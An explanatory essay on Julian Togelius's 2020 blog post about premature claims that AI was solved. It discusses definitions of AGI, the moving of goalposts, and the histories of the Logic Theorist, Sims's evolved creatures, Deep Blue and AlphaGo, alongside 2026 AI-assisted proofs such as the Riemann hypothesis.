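# Julian Togelius's "A very short history of some times we solved AI"

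## What the essay says and how its argument runs

*A very short history of some times we solved AI* is a short, partly sarcastic blog essay about how AI researchers greet their own breakthroughs. Julian Togelius lists machines that supposedly achieved true intelligence, and concludes that there is probably no such thing as general intelligence. He published the essay on 3 August 2020, a few weeks after OpenAI made GPT-3 public. GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text and can then write. Togelius is a professor at New York University who works on AI and games, and he later wrote the book *Artificial General Intelligence* (MIT Press, 2024).

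Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine with intelligence as broad as a human's. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, defines it as the intelligence of a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and concedes that the term is even less well defined than AI. Its opposite is narrow AI, which does a single thing. One example, from Penguin Random House's description of *Artificial General Intelligence*, is the world's best chess program, which cannot play Tetris. OpenAI prefers an economic definition. Its charter, quoted by Hanna and Bender (2025) in *The Myth of AGI*, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work."

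Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort the competing definitions by whether the machine must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether the tasks include anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. Togelius addresses neither question in his 2020 essay. He uses "Strong AI" and "real general artificial intelligence" without defining them, and his conclusion is much stronger on some definitions than on others.

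### Six announcements

The first half of the essay is six dated entries, each in the voice of an excited announcer. They cover the Logic Theorist (1956), which proved theorems in logic; Karl Sims's virtual creatures, which evolved in a simulated world and which Togelius dates to 1991; Deep Blue (1997), which beat the world chess champion; AlphaGo (2016), which beat a top Go player; and OpenAI's language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020).

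In most of the entries, the announcer presents some activity as the height of human thought, reports that a machine can now do it, and infers that the machine must be intelligent. Togelius has the announcer of the Logic Theorist, for example, declare it "inconceivable that anyone could have this mathematical ability without being highly intelligent." In the entries on Sims's creatures and AlphaGo, the announcer extrapolates instead. Evolution produced natural intelligence, so the creatures could become as intelligent as people "if they just keep evolving." A program that learned Go and then, after some tweaks, chess could presumably learn "basically anything." Inferring general ability from a single skill is a different mistake from assuming that a method that has made some progress will go all the way. When Togelius later explains what went wrong, he deals almost entirely with the first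 mistake.

The entries for GPT-2 and GPT-3 are word for word the same. Both praise language as our most important invention and end, "It really does seem like intelligence." The joke, which Togelius never explains, is fairly clearly that people excited about GPT-3 in 2020 were greeting as new what had already been greeted as new in 2019. The repetition also casts doubt on the four earlier entries, since a description that fits two systems equally well probably didn't describe either one well. But the identical wording also implies that nothing important had changed between the two models, and Togelius offers no argument for that.

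### Beyond the sarcasm

After the sixth entry, Togelius asks what he wants to say "beyond the sarcasm". His first point is about crying wolf. If researchers raise the specter of AGI at every breakthrough, people will stop taking them seriously, though he leaves it to the reader whether that would be a bad thing. The wolf does eventually come in the fable, and this point about credibility likewise gives no reason to think that any particular announcement is false.

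He then insists that the breakthroughs were real, deserved the attention they got, and brought unexpected performance to tasks that people thought needed "real" intelligence. Yet nobody now fears that the Logic Theorist or Deep Blue will take over the world, or even take anyone's job. He attributes this to people getting used to the machines, since humans presumably haven't become much smarter. Algorithms for search, optimization and learning that once made headlines as humanity's defeat now run inside office software, games, phone apps and cars. Once the technology works reliably, people stop calling it AI and find it a bit boring.

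When a machine masters a task that people thought essential to intelligence, people decide that the task did not need intelligence after all, and researchers pick another hard task. Togelius does not mind this, because each round teaches us something about the task. He calls the history of AI "a prolonged deconstruction of our concept of intelligence" and thinks it has taught us more about what intelligence is, or isn't, than psychology has. He thinks GPT-3 showed that producing superficially coherent text does not require general intelligence.

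Togelius's answer to when real general AI will arrive is "Probably never." He compares it to a cloud that looks solid from a distance but scatters as researchers drive into it. He argues that humans are "not generally intelligent" either. They have a collection of strategies for particular cognitive problems, all using various parts of the same brain. These strategies look general because people mostly meet problems from a world they built to be effective in. There are an astronomical number of other possible problems for which humans have no strategies and at which their brains might be very bad.

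Togelius thinks it "very likely" that someone could in the future build a computer system with approximately the capabilities of a human, but he doubts it would be worth the trouble. Such a system would probably be very complex, with lots of parts that don't work well together, and very hard to fine-tune. It would not necessarily be more general than systems that do useful jobs, so it might not be cost-efficient. He adds that perhaps someone will build one anyway, "for religious purposes or something like that."

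This is a large concession, because *Learning to Play* defines AGI as a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can do, and Togelius thinks we could very likely build something close to that. His "probably never" applies to something more demanding, either generality well beyond the human kind or a single faculty behind all human abilities. His only argument against the economic definition is the one about cost, which is a forecast he doesn't support with figures.

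### Moving goalposts

Many writers call moving the goalposts the AI effect, and the complaint is much older than the essay. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'". Chollet (2019) quotes the line in *On the Measure of Intelligence* to disagree with it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler made the same point around 1970, and Douglas Hofstadter repeated it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a popular book about minds and formal systems. People usually quote Tesler as saying "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", but the *CV* on his website says his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

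The popular version of Tesler's saying is about the label "AI", and it matches Togelius's remark that technology which works is no longer AI. Tesler's own version is about the concept of intelligence, which narrows every time a machine learns something.

Togelius had made a similar observation nine years earlier. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) list arithmetic, memory, chess and theorem proving as indicators of human intelligence that fell out of use once machines outperformed people at them. They also recall the old argument that serious progress on chess would necessarily yield insights and techniques for real-world problems, and they answer it with "well, no."

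Togelius takes the pattern to show that the tasks never needed intelligence and that people were mistaken to think they did. Tesler suspected instead that the judges may accept no evidence and would reclassify anything a machine did. He explains that many people define humanity partly by its allegedly unique intelligence, so for them whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else. Alan Turing saw another source of bias in 1948. In a passage that Gonçalves (2025) reproduces in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, Turing remarks that one person may consider an object intelligent while a second does not, because the second has found out the rules of its behavior. Gonçalves thinks this is one reason Turing wanted ordinary people, not experts on machines, as the judges in his test.

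Chollet, who thanks Togelius among others for comments on the draft, gives the most careful defense of the view that the tasks never showed intelligence in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using an ability that could also have been used to learn many other things. Skill at chess is therefore good evidence of intelligence in a person. A chess program doesn't acquire its skill this way, and its play shows the intelligence of the researchers who wrote it. Chollet concludes that a task can demonstrate intelligence in a machine only if the task consists of acquiring a broad range of new skills. A critic could therefore consistently accept a grandmaster's play as evidence of intelligence while rejecting Deep Blue's.

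Togelius's shorter version has a gap here. Deep Blue's success shows that chess does not require intelligence only if we already know on other grounds that Deep Blue has none. That is easy to establish for a chess computer, which can do almost nothing else. It is much harder for a language model, and Togelius simply assumes that GPT-3 is not generally intelligent. Without an independent check, a judge can conclude after every success that the task did not require intelligence, and nobody can tell whether that judge is open-minded or had already decided. Gonçalves asks who, before machines mastered language, would have claimed that learning and using it requires no intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, are harsher about hypotheses that are scaled back after each new success, calling them "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".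 A critic can avoid this charge by saying in advance which result would count as evidence of intelligence.

### Whether there is a general intelligence to reach

The history of AI does not establish that general intelligence is unreal. Chess programs show that something can play chess without a general capacity, but people might still use one when they play. Chollet looks at much the same history and still believes that humans, at least, have a general ability to learn. The essay's argument also has an internal tension. If humans are not generally intelligent, their own writing had already shown that coherent prose doesn't take general intelligence, and GPT-3 wasn't needed to show it.

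The claim has to rest on the argument about unfamiliar problems, which Goldfeder and colleagues develop further. They argue that evolution specialized humans for survival in the physical world, and that humans cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not very hard to write a program that plays far better. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That seems right, but it rules out only a very ambitious notion of generality. Someone who wants to build a machine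 with abilities as broad as a person's can accept the whole argument and still pursue that goal.

In 2011 Togelius was himself working with the ambitious notion. Schaul and colleagues start from a definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for whom intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}(\pi)$$

Here π is the agent, E is the set of all computable environments, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight, and simple environments count most. No one can calculate the sum, because no general procedure finds K. Schaul and colleagues therefore propose a workable substitute that replaces K with the length of any available description plus the logarithm of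 the environment's running time, sets a time limit, and tests the agent on a random sample of games.

In 2011 Togelius treated general intelligence as something to measure, and by 2020 he thought it probably did not exist. The two positions can be reconciled, because a score summed over many environments measures the range of environments an agent can handle, and an agent could score highly by using many separate tricks, without general intelligence.

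Togelius leaves out a different kind of evidence, which comes from psychology. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) lists the g factor, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904, among the main definitions of general intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and g is the statistical factor that their scores share. AI models show a similar pattern. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) reports an analysis in which Krakauer treated 39 models as the test-takers and 14 benchmarks as the tests. Up to early 2024, one shared factor explained as much as 92% of the variation in scores. Its share then fell to roughly 64% as models specialized for reasoning appeared, and models that improved on reasoning benchmarks tended to get worse on benchmarks that test execution.

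The fall fits Togelius's picture of separate strategies. The 64% fits it less well, though a shared factor might reflect little more than larger models doing better at everything. Chen and colleagues don't try to settle the matter; they say the view that even humans lack general intelligence is coherent, but set it aside as too disconnected from most discussion of AI.

### Hand-picked cases and unnamed announcers

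Togelius admits that his list is "very selective" and "just the first five things I could think of". (There are six entries, so he seems to count GPT-2 and GPT-3 as one.) It has no entries between 1956 and 1991. A list like this can show that premature announcements happen, but not how common they are or how they compare with the opposite error of saying machines will never do something that they later do.

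A bigger weakness is that Togelius neither quotes nor names the people who announced that AI was solved. Their excited sentences are his own paraphrase, and so is the claim that "everyone agreed" these tasks required true intelligence.

For chess, at least one real person, Hofstadter, fits the part fairly well. He speculated in 1979 that no program devoted exclusively to chess would ever beat everyone. Any that did would be "programs of general intelligence", and might say that they were bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In his *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Davis recalled the passage while thinking about Deep Blue and, allowing for hindsight, remembered finding the prediction far-fetched even in 1979.

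Others had doubted chess as a test long before that. According to Gonçalves, Turing was content to use chess as a first test of machine intelligence until his critics Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi objected in 1949. They dismissed chess because it was bound by rules, and demanded that a machine master human language. Anyone who shared their view could dismiss Deep Blue in 1997 without changing their standard. GPT-3 would have been harder for them to dismiss because it could produce human language.

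## The Logic Theorist and Karl Sims's evolved creatures

The Logic Theorist, the oldest machine on Togelius's list, is a program that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw finished in 1956. Newell and Shaw worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and Simon was a political scientist who studied how organizations make decisions. They wanted to learn how it is possible to solve difficult problems at all, and their report, *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957), is a case study in problem solving. In January 1956, Simon first ran the program without a computer. He gave his wife, three children and some graduate students each a card describing one component of the program, and had them carry out the steps by hand.

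### How the program found proofs

The problems came from the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The chapter deals with statements built from "not", "or" and "implies". The Logic Theorist stored the axioms along with theorems from earlier in the book. Given a new theorem, it worked backwards, searching the store for something that would yield the theorem. It had four methods:

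- Substitution: find a stored formula that turns into the goal when other expressions replace its variables.
- Detachment: to prove B, find a stored formula of the form "A implies B", then try to prove A.
- Forward chaining: to prove "A implies C", find a stored "A implies B", then try to prove "B implies C".
- Backward chaining: to prove "A implies C", find a stored "B implies C", then try to prove "A implies B".

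Some proofs need only substitution. Suppose the goal is to show that if a statement p implies its own negation, then p is false. One of the axioms looks similar:

$$(A \lor A) \to A$$

Putting not-p in place of A gives:

$$(\lnot p \lor \lnot p) \to \lnot p$$

*Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" is just another way to write "p implies not-p". Rewriting it gives the goal:

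$$(p \to \lnot p) \to \lnot p$$

The other three methods replace one problem with another. If substitution couldn't solve the new problem, the program added it to a list of subproblems and later applied all four methods to it, which could produce more subproblems. The resulting tree of subproblems grows exponentially, so Newell and Simon gave the program rules of thumb for skipping branches that looked unpromising. They called these rules heuristics, a word they took from the mathematician George Pólya, whose courses Newell had attended. Heuristic search saves a lot of time, but it can discard the branch that contains the proof.

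The program proved 38 of the chapter's first 52 theorems, and its proof of theorem 2.85 was shorter than the one in the book. Simon showed it to Russell, who was delighted. According to *The Logic Theorist and its children*, the three men wrote up their results with the program as a co-author, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* was apparently unwilling to publish a paper by a machine. In other accounts, the editors saw nothing notable in a new proof of an elementary theorem.

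Togelius's announcer says the machine "can prove new mathematical theorems as well as a human", but Whitehead and Russell had published all 38 theorems more than forty years earlier, and the only novelty was in the proofs. The logic was also so simple that a mechanical test, the truth table, could already decide whether any formula in it was valid. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that used a systematic procedure rather than imitating people. It proved all of the more than 200 theorems in the first five chapters of *Principia* in under three minutes of computing time, excluding input and printing.

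Wang's result is good evidence for Togelius's view that a machine can master a task without the abilities people use for it. It was more awkward for Newell and Simon, who also meant their program to explain human thinking. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wanted a theory that would predict how a problem solver performs on a given task and explain which processes produce that performance. Proving the theorems was not enough to show that people prove them the same way.

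### What Simon and Newell predicted

Togelius could have quoted a real announcement for this entry. In January 1956, Simon told a class, "Over Christmas, Al Newell and I invented a thinking machine." He later wrote that the Logic Theorist had solved the mind-body problem, the question of how matter can have a mind.

In *Heuristic Problem Solving: The Next Advance in Operations Research* (1958), Simon and Newell declared that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and that create". They expected the range of problems machines could handle to become, in the foreseeable future, "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". They were in effect announcing AGI before the term existed. They also predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion (unless the rules barred it), "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem",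 and write music that critics valued. By then, they expected, most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

None of this happened by 1968. The chess prediction came true in 1997. In 1996, William McCune's program EQP settled the Robbins problem, an algebra question from the 1930s. This was the first time a computer had proved a well-known open conjecture without a human proof to follow. Simon and Newell were right about what machines would do in chess and mathematics, but they expected it about thirty years too early. Togelius's list can't show that kind of error, because he records only that people got excited too early.

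The Logic Theorist's reception counts against Togelius's claim that "everyone agreed" the task needed true intelligence. When Newell and Simon presented the program at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field of AI its name, the other researchers were lukewarm. Pamela McCorduck thought that only Newell and Simon sensed its long-range significance.

### The boast comes true

Togelius wrote the line about a machine proving new theorems as well as a human as sarcasm, but by late 2026 it was an understatement. In May a language model from OpenAI resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls it the first somewhat famous problem solved by such a model. In July an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, and the result had gone through verification by the next morning, according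 to Roytburg (2026) in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, and in October it released 722 mathematical manuscripts on a single day.

Then, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it with a simple random model in which each whole number x above 1 is prime with probability 1/ln(x), independently of the others. The hypothesis says that the actual count of primes up to n differs from the model's expected count by at most roughly the square root of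 n.

Alpöge published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, but no readable paper. He first said the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted that this was a joke. The real figure is 60,000, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

The proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that, a day after the release, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers had accepted every step. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own check and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*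 (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that a second checker found no errors in 1,484,729 declarations. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, traces the tests to four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted for any proof of this kind eight days before this one, so nobody could change the criteria afterwards.

It is less clear how much of the proof to credit to the machine. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says that he had the two of them combine two ideas that worked in a toy setting and guided Claude to the analogous situation for the real problem, but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His example starts from an older argument by Stepanov that settles a relative of the hypothesis. The argument depends on a notion of multiplicity that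 is hard to find among the whole numbers, and Claude's idea was to imitate it with an extremely long chain of operations called theta lifts. This was a collaboration in which an expert chose the direction. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, so they are closer to a machine working "on its own", the phrase Togelius's announcer uses.

Hardly anyone expected the proof so soon. In August, Scientific American reported that the problem was no closer to a solution than it had been a week before. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) recalls that days before the announcement the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050. He adds that in 2024 the AI critic Gary Marcus scolded an OpenAI employee for misleading the public by even suggesting that AI might solve it. Togelius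 warns researchers about crying wolf, but in this case the experts made the opposite mistake and expected the proof too late.

The announcer's inference from skill to intelligence is still invalid, however hard the theorem. Williams points out that the ability behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so models that solve the hardest mathematical problems might still struggle to plan a wedding.

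Häggström expects the ability to carry over to at least AI research, which has much in common with mathematics. He also reports an exchange in which Togelius's lesson leads to a less reassuring conclusion. Someone suggested that if AI solved the problem sooner than expected, perhaps the problem was easier than expected. Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, agreed, but added that finding radically more efficient AI algorithms might then be easier than expected too. Togelius finds it reassuring that nobody fears the Logic Theorist any more, but if a machine can prove the Riemann hypothesis without general intelligence, it may also be able to do dangerous things without it.

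### Frantic goalposts

Nine days after the proof, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, complained about moved goalposts in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (Häggström, 2026). A fellow researcher had told him at a social gathering that AI is incapable of genuine creativity, since no AI has ever come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström responds that the moving of goalposts has never been "as intense and frantic as it is now". He imagines the same colleague, a few years on, watching an AI build a swarm of structures around the Sun and dismissing it for not having colonized the Milky Way yet.

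He also shows why this is a bad test. A mathematical question gains that kind of prestige through a social process that takes years, and the best models have been capable of independent research for less than one year. AI therefore fails the test almost by definition, whatever its abilities.

Togelius can reply to this, because he thinks that each time the goalposts move, people have learned something about the task. The best example comes from the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, though they don't set out to defend him. *After Math* (2026) distinguishes a logical proof, which a machine can check step by step, from an intelligible one, which lets mathematicians grasp why a statement is true and build on it. For most of history the two went together, because nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without first understanding the main ideas. With AI, a proof can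 now be logical without being intelligible. This shows something about what proving involves that would probably have been harder to see as clearly without the machines.

Whether De Toffoli and Duede have moved a goalpost is harder to judge. They published the distinction in September, after the Navier–Stokes result but ten weeks before the Riemann proof, and they cite a 1994 essay by the mathematician William Thurston on the importance of understanding, so the standard is older than the machines it now excludes. After the Riemann proof, though, their article *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* made intelligibility to humans part of what a proof is, and its introduction advertises "a radical new definition". Wanting to understand a proof is reasonable, but refusing to call it a proof until someone does looks much more like what Häggström is complaining about.

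A machine could at least meet this standard, and work on it has already begun. Five days after the original release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a 265-page guide for human readers, which for now reduces the result to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". If AI systems also explain why it is true, critics who ask for understanding will have to accept the explanation or find a new objection.

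The dispute over Navier–Stokes was more precise. OpenAI's solution relied on an external force in the equations, which the official problem allows but experts usually leave out. In Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, the reporter predicted that some mathematicians would call this a loophole. Changing the standard does little harm when everyone can see the new one, and these mathematicians had a clear demand, the same result without the force. In November, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a version that dropped it, although Tao described the written argument as still incomplete.

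In September, Buckmaster wrote of Navier–Stokes, "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment," referring to the computer's defeat of the world chess champion in 1997. For the Riemann proof, Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, prefers a comparison with Move 37, a surprising move that AlphaGo played in 2016. Both comparisons refer to entries on Togelius's list, and he could take them as a hint that people will get used to these results too. De Toffoli and Duede object that mathematics isn't a game. A chess victory also settles only a match, while the Riemann proof established hundreds of results that mathematicians had already proved on the condition that the hypothesis is true.

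### Sims's creatures

Togelius dates his second entry, on the simulated animals that Karl Sims bred, to 1991. The correct date is 1994, when Sims, a computer graphics researcher at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, published *Evolving Virtual Creatures*. Togelius may have confused it with Sims's 1991 paper, *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*, which was about breeding pictures, with a person choosing the ones to keep.

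Each creature grew from a graph, a set of nodes with arrows between them. A node described a rigid block's size, the joint that attached it to its parent, and how many times it could repeat. An arrow specified where to attach the next block, at what angle and scale, and whether to mirror it. An arrow from a node back to itself produced a chain of similar blocks, such as a tail, and two arrows to the same node could produce a pair of legs. Every node also contained a smaller graph for control, in which sensors measured joint angles, contact or light. Simple units added or multiplied signals or generated waves, and the results set the forces at the joints. Copying a limb therefore also copied its controller, and body and behavior evolved together.

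Sims's software placed the creatures in a physical simulation with collisions, friction and gravity. For swimming, he turned gravity off and added the drag of a thick fluid. The software ran each creature for a short time and scored it on how well it swam, walked, jumped or followed a light. It then kept the best fifth and filled the other places with their mutated and recombined offspring. A typical population had 300 creatures, and a run lasted 50 to 100 generations. On a computer with 32 processors, 100 generations took about three hours.

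Selection rewards whatever the score measures, which is not always what the programmer intended. Tall creatures could score well at walking by falling over, so Sims let every creature collapse before the test began. He also warned that evolution would exploit any bug in the physics that provided free energy. In a second 1994 paper, he replaced the solo tests with contests between two creatures that started on opposite sides of a cube. The creature closer to the cube at the end won. Some evolved arms to grab the cube, and others blocked their opponents.

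The announcer's claim, "more effective than any human-designed movements", goes beyond what Sims tested, since he didn't compare his creatures with hand-made designs. Sims's own forecast was the much milder one that such methods would perhaps offer "a practical pathway toward the creation of intelligent behavior".

### Why the creatures stopped improving

The creatures did not keep evolving as the announcer imagined. Twenty-two years later, in *On the Difficulty of Co-Optimizing Morphology and Control in Evolved Virtual Creatures* (2016), Nick Cheney, Josh Bongard and colleagues called the field "suspiciously stagnant". Evolved creatures were not much more complex than Sims's, even though computers had become vastly faster.

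Part of the explanation is how the creatures were scored. Swimming quickly in empty water takes a good shape and a steady rhythm but no memory or planning, so selection didn't favor those abilities, and more generations only improved the stroke. Populations also became uniform as the offspring of a few successful creatures took over. Sims noticed this and got variety by starting many separate runs.

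Another obstacle, according to Cheney and colleagues, is that a controller adapts to one particular body, so almost any change to the body makes the creature worse at first. Selection then removes the creature before its controller can adapt, and bodies stop changing early in the run. In later work, the same group temporarily protected creatures with new bodies from competition. This gave the controllers time to adapt, and evolution found better designs.

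Scale matters too. A run of 100 generations tests at most 30,000 creatures, while natural evolution had billions of years and enormous populations. Its environment also consisted largely of other evolving organisms, whereas a flat floor with one cube soon runs out of new problems. The announcer is right that evolution produced intelligence, but Sims's set-up reproduced very little of what may have made that possible.

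Researchers in open-ended evolution try to build systems that keep producing new things. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley dropped the fixed goal and rewarded creatures for being different from earlier ones. In 2011 they combined this with competition among similar creatures, and a single run produced many kinds of working body. In 2019 Rui Wang, Lehman, Jeff Clune and Stanley introduced POET, which evolves obstacle courses along with the walkers that cross them and moves walkers between courses. Some walkers learned to cross courses that direct training failed to solve, because they had learned useful skills on other courses. But POET could only build courses from the kinds of obstacle its designers had provided, so what it could produce was still limited, though less so than in earlier systems.

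More recent systems use language models to achieve more with evolution. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues let a coding program rewrite its own code, tested each new version on programming tasks, and kept an archive of possible ancestors that included weaker versions. Its score on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. This is a striking gain, and much closer to the announcer's hopes than Sims's swimming creatures. However, the language model inside the program never changed and had already been trained on a huge amount of human writing, whereas the announcer expected evolution to produce intelligence from scratch.

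## Deep Blue, AlphaGo and the test of an unfamiliar game

IBM built Deep Blue, the third machine on Togelius's list, to play chess and nothing else. In May 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Like the Logic Theorist, it worked by search, but in chess an opponent chooses every second move.

### How Deep Blue chose its moves

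Game-tree search starts from the current position. The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on to a fixed depth. A scoring function then rates each final position, using features such as the remaining pieces and the safety of the kings. The program works backwards from these scores, keeping the highest when it is its own turn and the lowest when it is the opponent's, because a good opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. This rule, called minimax, selects the move with the best guaranteed result.

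The trouble is the number of positions. A chess player has about 35 legal moves on average, so looking six moves ahead (three by each side) gives:

$$35^6 \approx 1.8 \text{ billion positions}$$

Alpha-beta pruning removes most of them without changing the answer. Suppose the program already knows that move A leaves it no worse than level. It starts on move B and finds a reply that costs it a knight. It can drop B at once, because the opponent's other replies could only make B look worse. If the program always happens to examine the best moves first, the count falls to:

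$$2 \times 35^3 - 1 = 85{,}749$$

That is about twice the square root of the original number, so a program with ideal pruning can look almost twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation.

Deep Blue had 480 special-purpose chips and could examine about 200 million positions a second. At that speed, a search twelve moves deep would take around 18 seconds with ideal pruning, but real programs take longer because they have to guess which moves to try first. Deep Blue's designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, later reported that it searched about twelve moves deep in three minutes, and much deeper in lines full of checks and captures.

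### The opponent as announcer

Togelius's announcer says that a chess player must "understand your adversary" and take the adversary's style into account. Deep Blue did neither. Minimax always assumes the same opponent, who shares the program's scoring function and never makes a mistake. IBM's engineers and the grandmaster Joel Benjamin adjusted the program between games, so any adaptation to Kasparov came from them.

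Togelius's paraphrase for Deep Blue can be compared with a real announcement by its opponent, Kasparov. After playing an earlier version in 1996, he wrote in *Time* that he could smell "a new kind of intelligence across the table". AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* records that after his 1997 defeat he said he sometimes saw deep intelligence and creativity in the machine's moves, and suggested that human players had intervened in the second game. IBM, by contrast, said on its website for the match that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence.

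One move in the first game shows how easily an opponent can read too much into a machine's play. Campbell told the statistician Nate Silver that a bug had left Deep Blue unable to select a move, so it played one at random. Silver published the story in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). Kasparov's team took the odd move as a sign that the machine had calculated extraordinarily far ahead. The move looked less intelligent once people knew how it had come about, as in Turing's remark of 1948.

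Deep Blue could only play chess. The rules were built into its chips, so even a small change to how a piece moves would have required new hardware. It is also hard to see 1997 in the chess ratings as a moment "after which nothing would ever be the same". According to AI Impacts, the ratings of the best chess programs on ordinary computers rose at a fairly regular pace from 1984 to 2018, and the largest jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of normal progress. Those ratings leave out Deep Blue because it used special hardware.

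### Why Go needed something else

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. There are about 250 legal moves a turn. The twelve-move search that would take Deep Blue 18 seconds in chess would take four weeks in Go, again with ideal pruning. Scoring was an even bigger problem, and nobody managed to write a good scoring function by hand. A chess program can get a rough idea of who is ahead by counting pieces, but all stones in Go are alike, and it may take fifty moves to show that a group that looked safe was already dead.

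Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to evaluate positions. Its designers, David Silver, Aja Huang and colleagues, described the method in *Nature* in January 2016. They first trained a neural network on 30 million positions from games between strong players until it predicted the human's next move 57% of the time. They then improved this "policy network" by having it play against earlier versions of itself. Finally, they trained a "value network" to estimate who will win from a given position, using another 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play.

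The two networks guide a method known as Monte Carlo tree search, which grows the tree unevenly and spends its effort on promising lines. Each pass starts at the current position and moves down the tree, at every step taking the move that maximizes

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

Q is the average result of earlier passes through move a, P is the probability that the policy network gives the move, N counts the visits so far, and c is a constant. The second term starts high for moves the policy network rates as likely and shrinks as visits increase, so the search gradually comes to rely on results instead of the network's initial probabilities. At the end of the branch, the program combines the value network's estimate with the outcome of one quick game played to the finish, and updates the averages for each move on the branch. After many thousands of passes, it plays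 the move with the most visits.

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had rated as unlikely, and AlphaGo played badly for some time afterward.

AlphaZero, the "newer version" in the essay, followed in 2017. Starting from random play and using no human games, one algorithm reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). But it trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network could not play Go. Programmers also had to supply the exact rules, because the search has to compute the position each move leads to. As *Learning to Play* points out, they also designed by hand the input and output layers, which represent the board and the moves.

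Some much older programs were broader in this respect. Barney Pell's Metagamer, from 1992, could play a family of chess-like games from a description of their rules, and programs in Stanford's general game playing competitions have to do this for any game in the tournament. These programs generate for themselves what AlphaZero's designers had to build, but they play far worse.

### "Basically anything"

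Togelius mocks the presumption, voiced by his essay's announcer, that AlphaGo "could be taught to do basically anything". DeepMind's public claim in 2016 was more careful. Demis Hassabis wrote on Google's blog that the methods were general-purpose and that he hoped they could one day help with problems "from climate modelling to complex disease analysis".

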